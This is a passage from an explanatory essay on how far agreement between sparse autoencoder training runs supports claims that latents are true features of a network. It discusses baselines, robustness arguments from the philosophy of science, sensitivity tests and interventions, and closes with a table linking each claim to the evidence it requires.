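where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a match with exactly half the effect of the original only just passes. Li trained five seeds in each setting and tested 2,560 matched pairs:

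| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 20% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 52% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 70% | 79% | 89% |

"Both cosines" means the decoder and encoder cosines, as in the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose. Every pair that passed met this criterion, but many pairs that met it failed, including two in five at layer 6 of DINOv2. The requirement is harder to meet with more seeds. Only 8% of the sampled latents at that layer passed with their matches in all four other autoencoders, compared with 58% in the most favourable setting.

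Chance does not explain these passes. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained autoencoders.

The low pass rate at layer 6 may partly reflect the number of active latents in the autoencoders Li trained there. They averaged 552 active latents per token, compared with 76 in the setting with the highest pass rate, and too many active latents can allow many different solutions. The experiment covers only vision encoders, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

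Li also compares what the two latents add to the activations at their own layer, which predicts the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs. The error at that layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how similarly the two latents activate, and r is the ratio of their activation sizes. Even with the best possible r, this equals 1 − c²ρ². It is therefore at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair at the usual threshold, with a decoder cosine of 0.7, cannot reach that, however closely its activations agree.

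Passing the test shows that the effect does not depend on the seed, which is more useful than knowing only that the directions are similar. It does not show what the latent represents. Li wanted to use labelled objects in the images to check whether latents kept their meaning across seeds, but over 90% of the sampled latents did not clearly correspond to any labelled object.

### Partly random autoencoders

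Agreement cannot show that latents are meaningful, so researchers often use benchmark scores as further evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether those scores can be used to distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one.

The first experiments used synthetic data containing 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. The autoencoders had the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

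When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, BatchTopK did about as well as TopK, but that data had far fewer features per dimension.

When features occur with unequal frequencies, runs with different seeds would probably miss the same rare features, as in the clustered data of Song and colleagues. However, Korznikov and colleagues did not compare runs with each other.

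For real activations, they trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B and prevented some parts from learning freely:

- frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at random values
- soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start
- frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random

The results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, were:

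| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test uses a single latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others. The soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 on automatic explanations, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

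Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Across all models and layers, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The other differences may also be real, since three seeds per comparison may be too few to detect them. The results support the weaker claim that an autoencoder can score well on these benchmarks without a freely learned dictionary.

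The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has almost no chance of pointing closely along a given feature, but it can have a large component along one. The encoder can also learn freely, and it determines when a latent is active, which is what explanations describe. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents had explanation scores above 0.7.

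Comparing seeds should make the soft-frozen dictionaries easy to detect. Suppose two runs start from perpendicular random directions and both move as far as allowed toward the same feature. The cosine between the resulting directions would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the usual threshold. So a seed-agreement test can rule out a dictionary that passes on explanation scores.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the best five latents, because autoencoders may represent concepts with groups of latents, which would make testing them one at a time unfair. The trained autoencoders beat the best partly random ones by 3% to 8%, a margin the team considers too small to support the claim. The team also points out that people usually label and edit single latents, so a dictionary whose latents work only in groups would not suit those uses. They describe their work as a criticism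 of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

### Explanations from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues had raised a similar problem in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and still obtained plausible explanations for the latents.

Those explanations may be accurate. Even with random weights, a network's activations depend on which words it receives, so a latent can respond reliably to a particular word, and an explanation can correctly name that word. But such an explanation describes a pattern in the text, not something the network learned to represent.

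Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and also measured stability, which gives a partial answer. Explanation scores were again high for the random network, but few of its latents were stable, over a wide range of matching thresholds. A large share were stable in the trained network. Agreement between seeds therefore depends on more than the text and the autoencoder's design, and it provides information that explanation scores do not.

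The random network's activations could still have structure despite the low agreement. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a random network still gives each one its own vector. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents cannot represent each token separately, so autoencoders trained from different seeds might represent different tokens or group them differently. The experiment compares one trained network with one random network and does not test whether the stable latents in the trained network match its features.

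Agreement between runs can reveal latents that depend on the seed, including those of a soft-frozen autoencoder, while explanation scores can reveal latents that respond to nothing recognisable. Neither check is good at detecting a recognisable latent that has the same exceptions in every run, such as a latent for words starting with S that never activates on "short".

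## What must accompany stability before it supports a claim about true features

Agreement between runs supports a decomposition only to the extent that a wrong decomposition would have produced less agreement. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

### How far restarts can raise confidence

Suppose a researcher has found a latent in one run and considers three possibilities. The latent may match a true feature. It may be a random error, peculiar to that seed. Or it may be a shared error, which the objective or some other fixed choice produces in nearly every run. All the numbers in this example are invented:

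| | Probability at the start | Chance that a new run agrees | After one agreement | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| Random error | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| Shared error | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.284 | 0.286 |

Each row's updated probability is its original probability times its chance of agreement, divided by the sum of these products over all three rows. For "correct", that is 0.475/0.668 = 0.711.

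The first restart is worth running because it almost eliminates random error, but that leaves little for later restarts to eliminate. As more runs agree, the probability of "correct" approaches 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 and goes no higher. "Correct" starts out 2.5 times as probable as "shared error" and remains so even after a thousand agreeing runs, because agreement is equally likely under both.

The ceiling depends on how likely a shared error was to begin with. With starting probabilities of 0.2 for "correct" and 0.5 for "shared error", the ceiling would be 0.29. A latent for a general concept with many specific cases is prone to absorption, so its ceiling should be lower than that of a latent for one rare word.

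The calculation also assumes that correct latents and shared errors are equally likely to recur. If shared errors recurred only half the time, each agreement would favour "correct" over "shared error" by a factor of 1.9, and five agreements would raise the probability of "correct" to 0.98. But correct latents can be less stable than shared errors, for example when spare latents give each run several good candidates for one feature. If the chance of agreement is 0.5 for "correct" and 0.95 for "shared error", the first agreement raises the probability of "correct" to 0.56 and the second lowers it to 0.41.

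A different kind of test can raise the probability that a latent is correct above the limit that restarts can reach, however many seeds are used. Suppose correct latents pass some test 90% of the time and shared errors pass it 10% of the time. Passing it once after the restarts multiplies the odds that a latent is correct by nine, which raises the probability from 0.71 to 0.96.

### Independent lies

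Philosophers of science have argued about the same inference under the name of robustness. A result is robust if several different methods lead to it. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) advised biologists whose models all contained false simplifications to study a problem with several models that simplify differently but share a biological assumption. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

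Levins also gave an example of agreement that misleads. Two population models imply that species with a high growth rate r have smaller average populations. One is the logistic equation, where x is the population and K is the number that the environment can support:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

The other model is a system of many predator and prey species. The two models agreed because they shared a flaw, which Levins identified. In each, a high r speeds up growth but also speeds up the crash when the population is too large, an effect nobody intended when defining r. Subtracting a term px for predation from outside can reverse the result. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the population settles at 500 for r = 0.2 and at 800 for r = 0.5.

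The philosopher William Wimsatt made the demand for independence more precise in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), which discusses the long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. If n methods each mislead with probability p, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead is pⁿ. For five methods that each fail 20% of the time, that is 0.00032. But if an error shared by all restarts has probability 0.2, running five restarts doesn't reduce that probability.

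Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that robustness alone cannot establish truth. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, restates their argument as three cases. If one of the models is known to be true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If all the models are known to be false, their agreement doesn't make the result true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that models that share an assumption cannot be independent.

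Levins answered that the models share a core C and differ in a variable part V. If C together with each admissible V implies the result, then C alone implies it. Whether C is true is a separate question, which he relied on observation to answer.

Restarts vary the seed but share a core, which consists of the objective, the architecture, the width, L0, the training recipe and the data. If ten seeds agree on a latent, that is good evidence that the core leads to that latent, but no evidence that the core suits the network. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the corresponding point about models in general. A result that doesn't need one false assumption may still come from another that all the models share.

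Scientists usually don't have full independence, though, and Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that they don't need it. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Robert Brown first saw it in pollen from one wildflower and suspected that these particular grains caused it. He then found it in other pollen, in other organic matter and finally in inorganic particles. The experiments had almost everything in common, including the water and the way of suspending the particles, so a flaw in one would often have been a flaw in all. They were still valuable because each new material ruled out a particular rival explanation. The inorganic particles, for example, ruled out the explanation that a vital force caused the motion.

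On this view, which Schupbach adapts from the philosopher Paul Horwich in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, evidence is diverse if it is improbable under the rivals to a hypothesis. More restarts are like more grains from the same flower. A useful new run changes whatever the suspected error depends on, even if it changes nothing else. Schupbach admits that the account is incomplete, partly because scientists can seldom list every rival. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the account's limits when the different methods are models rather than experiments. That distinction matters here too, because training a second autoencoder with another objective resembles changing a model's assumptions, while intervening on the language model is an experiment.

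### Changing the training recipe

The easiest way to go beyond restarts is to change one fixed choice at a time. Each change can expose some errors and leaves others in place:

| Change | Error it can expose | Error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | absorption, which fell from 0.49 to 0.05 with a Matryoshka objective | errors that both objectives reward |
| Architecture | limits of one encoder, such as ReLU latents that could not isolate inner clusters | limits common to both encoders |
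| Width | hedging in dictionaries that are too narrow | hedging at every width tried |
| L0 | blends that form when too few latents can be active | blends at every L0 tried |
| Training data | quirks of one collection of text | features too rare in any ordinary text |

The score has to be able to detect the suspected error. Absorption, for example, does not change a parent latent's decoder direction, so a comparison between a standard autoencoder and a Matryoshka autoencoder has to include activations as well as decoder cosines.

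Changes in L0 are hard to interpret because no single value suits every concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of blending below an L0 of about 200 in some layers of Gemma-2-2B. But *A is for Absorption* found that latents for first letters classified most accurately at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the same model, and at 50 to 100 in the second half. The paper warns against treating these values as optimal, because the results also varied by letter. A latent that weakens at an L0 of 200 is therefore not necessarily an artefact of low L0.

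A latent that disappears in a wider dictionary isn't necessarily an error, because the wider dictionary may have split it in two, for example into separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. Before calling the original latent unstable, a researcher should check whether a few latents in the wider dictionary together replace it.

All these variations still rebuild the same activations from a sparse sum of directions. In the coloured-shapes example, switching from TopK to L1, or retraining on more pictures of the same kind, would not show that later layers read colour and shape separately.

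### Checking a uniqueness theorem

A uniqueness theorem can establish more than any series of variations. If its conditions hold, it rules out every other dictionary of the same size and sparsity, including those nobody has thought of.

The theorem's conditions are hard to check on a language model, because the researcher would have to know the number of true features and the maximum number k that can be active at once. The dictionary would also have to reconstruct the data exactly or very nearly. A BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents explained only 72% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B. With that much error, a researcher cannot use the theorem to support the dictionary.

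Even a perfect reconstruction does not show which value of k, the maximum number of active features, is correct. With k = 1, the combinations of colour and shape were the unique exact solution. The theorem is therefore most useful in synthetic tests and as a list of assumptions to state openly. For example, a researcher who writes "unique, given at most 50 active features" lets readers see the assumption and dispute it.

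### Planting features that resemble the real ones

If a method cannot find features that researchers planted in the data, its agreement across restarts on real data deserves little trust. But finding planted features shows only that the method can handle the difficulties present in the planted data.

Feature frequencies in the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues are realistically uneven. The rarest features can be about 20,000 times rarer than the most common, and this unevenness cut TopK's recovery by more than half. But each feature occurs independently of the others, so the test cannot reveal absorption, which appeared in the toy model of *A is for Absorption* only when two features formed a hierarchy.

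For a claim about first letters, a researcher could plant 26 letter directions and several thousand word directions in synthetic activations. Each word direction would always occur with the direction for its first letter, and as often as the word does in real text. The researcher would then know exactly which words should activate the latent for S. If the method recovered a latent that was active on all of them, including common words with their own latents, absorption would be a less likely explanation of the agreement on real activations.

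SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, already includes hierarchical and correlated features, but no synthetic test can show whether a real language model resembles the synthetic one. The researchers chose to make the planted features linear directions, and that assumption would fail for a representation with several inseparable dimensions.

### Beating a null baseline

A null baseline is the score that a method reaches where the claimed structure is absent. Different baselines remove different kinds of structure.

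- An untrained network still receives real text, so it reveals latents that come from the words alone.
- A partly random autoencoder reveals scores that don't depend on learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues got explanation scores almost as high this way as after full training.
- Artificial activations with the right averages and correlations reveal what the overall shape of the data can produce by itself.

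Li included the last kind in the experiment on vision encoders by training some autoencoders on Gaussian noise with the same covariance (how coordinates vary together) as the real activations. Li matched 2,560 latents from a real autoencoder to latents from one of these noise autoencoders. In one setting, none had nearly the same effect on the output as its match, and in another, one did. This shows that latents learned from real activations do not match those learned from noise. A researcher would also have to compare the noise autoencoders with each other to learn how much agreement covariance alone can produce.

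A baseline must go through the same search as the real result. *A is for Absorption* searches about 16,000 latents for the one closest to its probe for S-words. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the best of 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.08 with the probe. The latent for "short" has a higher cosine, 0.12. But the paper's absorption rate requires a cosine of only 0.025, which about one random direction in nine would exceed. The rate therefore excludes chance matches mainly by also requiring that the latent have a large effect on the model's answer.

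Beating all of these baselines rules out agreement that comes from chance, from the words alone or from a lenient score, but it does not rule out errors that build on real structure. For example, a latent that responds to words starting with S but misses "short" would beat every baseline.

### Whether a latent responds to everything its label covers

People usually label a latent after reading the passages on which it is most active. Those passages show what the latent responds to but not what it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for the misses. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to its activating examples, and they estimate it as follows:

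1. Run the language model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 short passages that activate the latent. Ten are its strongest examples, and the other five come from across its range, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.
2. Give these passages to another language model and have it write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the first model and the autoencoder.
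4. Report the fraction of texts that activate the latent.

The writing model is not given a description of the latent. In early trials, adding an automatic description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Including a description would also make failures ambiguous, since either an unreliable latent or a bad description could be the cause.

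The largest test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. Most of the latents that Tian and colleagues could score did well. But of the 1,347 with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. The paper's phrase "many interpretable features" is therefore a little strong. Still, these failures could not be detected from the explanation scores, and the overall correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

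To check whether the writing model had produced bad texts, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages, and rated only one failed text unrelated. So the failed texts did look like cases the latent should have covered. Some latents may respond to a detail that people overlook, in which case the latent is consistent and the label is wrong. Either way, the results cast doubt on the claim that the latent tracks the labelled concept.

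Average sensitivity fell as width increased across seven kinds of autoencoder. Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity with a known cause. Absorption also gets worse with width, so it could contribute to the decline.

The test left out latents that were too rare or that stopped responding when the researchers shortened their examples. In the million-latent autoencoder, this left only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents. Ten texts are also too few to reliably detect occasional misses. A latent that misses 5% of its cases would still respond to all ten about 60% of the time, and a researcher would need 59 texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

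More importantly, sensitivity depends on the examples, not the label. Suppose a latent responds only to lowercase words that start with S. Its examples would be lowercase, so the new texts would probably be lowercase too, and the latent could score 100% even though it misses "Sweden", which also fits the label "starts with S". To test the label, a researcher has to collect cases that fit its definition. This is easy for first letters, because a word list contains all the cases. For "deception" or "harmful request", someone has to decide what counts, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

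Both tests can catch an error that every run shares, which a comparison of seeds cannot. If ten latents from ten seeds all miss "short", checking them against the word list reveals the error in each one. Neither test can establish that the language model uses the latent's direction.

### Intervening on the model

Showing that the model uses a direction takes an experiment in which the researcher changes the direction and observes what the model does. A probe is not enough because, as *A is for Absorption* notes, it can find information in the activations that the model never uses.

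A good intervention begins with a prediction that could fail. If a direction represents "starts with S", removing it should make the model worse at identifying the first letter of every S-word. It should have little effect on answers about words that start with other letters, or about what the S-words mean. Removing a random direction of equal size should not have this effect.

The experiment on "short" shows why it helps to remove part of a latent as well as all of it. The second ablation, which left out the "starts with S" direction, showed that this direction was the part that mattered. From the first ablation alone, which switched off the whole latent, one might have concluded that the model stores the spelling of "short" as a fact about the word.

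Li's comparison across seeds is also an intervention, but it tests only whether two matched latents have the same effect on the output. It can catch differences that a comparison within one layer misses. In one pair, the latents added nearly the same thing to the activations, with an error of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25. But the error at the output was 0.45, and it stayed above the limit on new images. Two latents with the same flaw would still pass, because the test doesn't use labels.

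Intervention results can also be misleading. Removing a direction may push the activations into a state that never occurs normally, so the damage may not reflect ordinary use. Two overlapping directions can have similar effects, so an intervention may not distinguish them. The result also applies only to the task and layer tested. On the first-letter task, for example, finding no effect after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B would not show whether the model had used the direction earlier, before copying the letter elsewhere.

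### When different methods share a bias

Someone could object that agreement across objectives or architectures has the same weakness as agreement across restarts. Restarts share an objective, different objectives share the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, and different architectures usually train on similar text. Levins's two population models also shared assumptions, although they looked different.

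The objection is right. In the earlier example, we can split the 0.2 for shared error into 0.15 for errors that depend on the objective and 0.05 for errors that all sparse autoencoders make. After many restarts, we then switch to a new objective, under which errors of the first kind recur only 5% of the time. If the latent still appears, the probability that it is correct rises from 0.71, the limit for restarts alone, to 0.90. Further objectives of this sort could raise it to at most 0.5/0.55 = 0.91, because they would not rule out the errors that all sparse autoencoders make.

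Raising confidence that the features are true any further requires evidence that doesn't pass through a sparse autoencoder. Word lists and interventions qualify, and though each has weaknesses, they differ from the autoencoder's. For example, an L0 that is too low can blend latents without affecting which words start with S. As in other sciences, some doubt will always remain about errors that nobody has identified.

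A second objection is that the test may instead be too strict. A true feature may fail to appear because the second method is poor, so requiring latents to survive every change would reject good ones along with bad ones.

A method that recovers few true features can still provide good evidence for a latent when it finds it, but failing to find the latent is almost no evidence against it. In the synthetic test with unequal frequencies, JumpReLU recovered fewer than 10% of the true features. Suppose a true feature has an 8% chance of appearing in such an autoencoder and an artefact has a 1% chance. If the latent appears, the odds that it is a true feature increase by a factor of eight. If it does not appear, the odds are multiplied by 0.92/0.99, or about 0.93, so they barely change.

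A researcher could dismiss every failure this way. To prevent this, they should decide in advance which methods count, based on how well each recovers planted features, and report the results from all of them. If a method that usually finds this kind of feature doesn't find it, the claim should get weaker. The researcher should also check whether the feature appears in another form, such as split across several latents or as a plane that different runs divide along different axes.

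### One latent and the letter S

Suppose ten runs of one recipe on Gemma-2-2B all produce a latent that is most active on words starting with S. This supports the claim that the recipe reliably produces such a latent. A paper would need more evidence to claim that it had found the model's "starts with S" feature.

If no comparable latent appears in an untrained copy of the network, the paper can also claim that the latent reflects something the network learned. This test is fairly easy to pass because an untrained network gives each token an unrelated random vector, so S-words share no direction for an autoencoder to find.

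The next step is to train dictionaries with other objectives, widths and values of L0. If the latent appears in all of these dictionaries and is active on the same words, the paper can drop the words "this recipe" and write that several methods find it. If it appears only at a low L0, the claim has to include that condition. If wider dictionaries split it by case, "a group of latents" is more accurate than "a latent".

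Then the researcher tests the latent on the whole word list. For a latent like 6510, the Gemma Scope latent that misses "short", the researcher should weaken the claim to "active on most words that start with S, with exceptions that include 'short'". Finding the same exception in all ten runs would make an accident of one seed less likely and point toward absorption, but the claim would still need the weaker wording. If a Matryoshka autoencoder then produced a latent that covers "short", the researcher could attribute the exception to the first autoencoder's training objective with some confidence.

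Finally, suppose that removing the latent's direction makes the model worse at naming the first letter of words that start with S, including "short", and barely affects its other answers. The paper can then claim that the model uses this direction to name the first letter of those words. This claim is about the direction, so it can be true even if the latent is off when it should be on. If the intervention has no effect, the paper should describe the latent as a pattern in the activations and leave open whether the model uses it.

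Calling a direction "the model's 'starts with S' feature" is an even stronger claim. It implies that the model uses the same direction in every task that requires this information, such as writing alliteration or sorting a list. The published evidence on first letters comes from a single task. Until someone tests the others, the evidence supports only "a direction that the model uses in this task".

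### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The latent does not depend on the seed. | Restarts match in direction and in activations. | Every run may share an error. |
| It does not depend on one training recipe. | It recurs when the objective, architecture, width, L0 and data change, in methods that recover realistic planted features. | All the methods may share a false assumption. |
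| It reflects something the network learned. | It beats baselines from an untrained network and from artificial activations, after the same search. | It may be a distorted version of what the network learned. |
| It tracks the concept in its label. | It is active on fresh cases chosen from the label's definition, including specific ones that other latents might absorb, and silent elsewhere. | The model may not use it. |
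| The model uses its direction in a task. | Removing or adding the direction changes the output as predicted, and random changes of equal size do not. | The model may use other directions in other tasks. |
| It is the model's feature for the concept. | All of the above, with interventions in several tasks and no rival direction that explains them as well. | The concept may not correspond to a single direction. |
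| The whole dictionary is the true one. | The conditions of a uniqueness theorem hold, including the right width and sparsity, and interventions support the parts. | For language models, nobody can yet check these conditions. |
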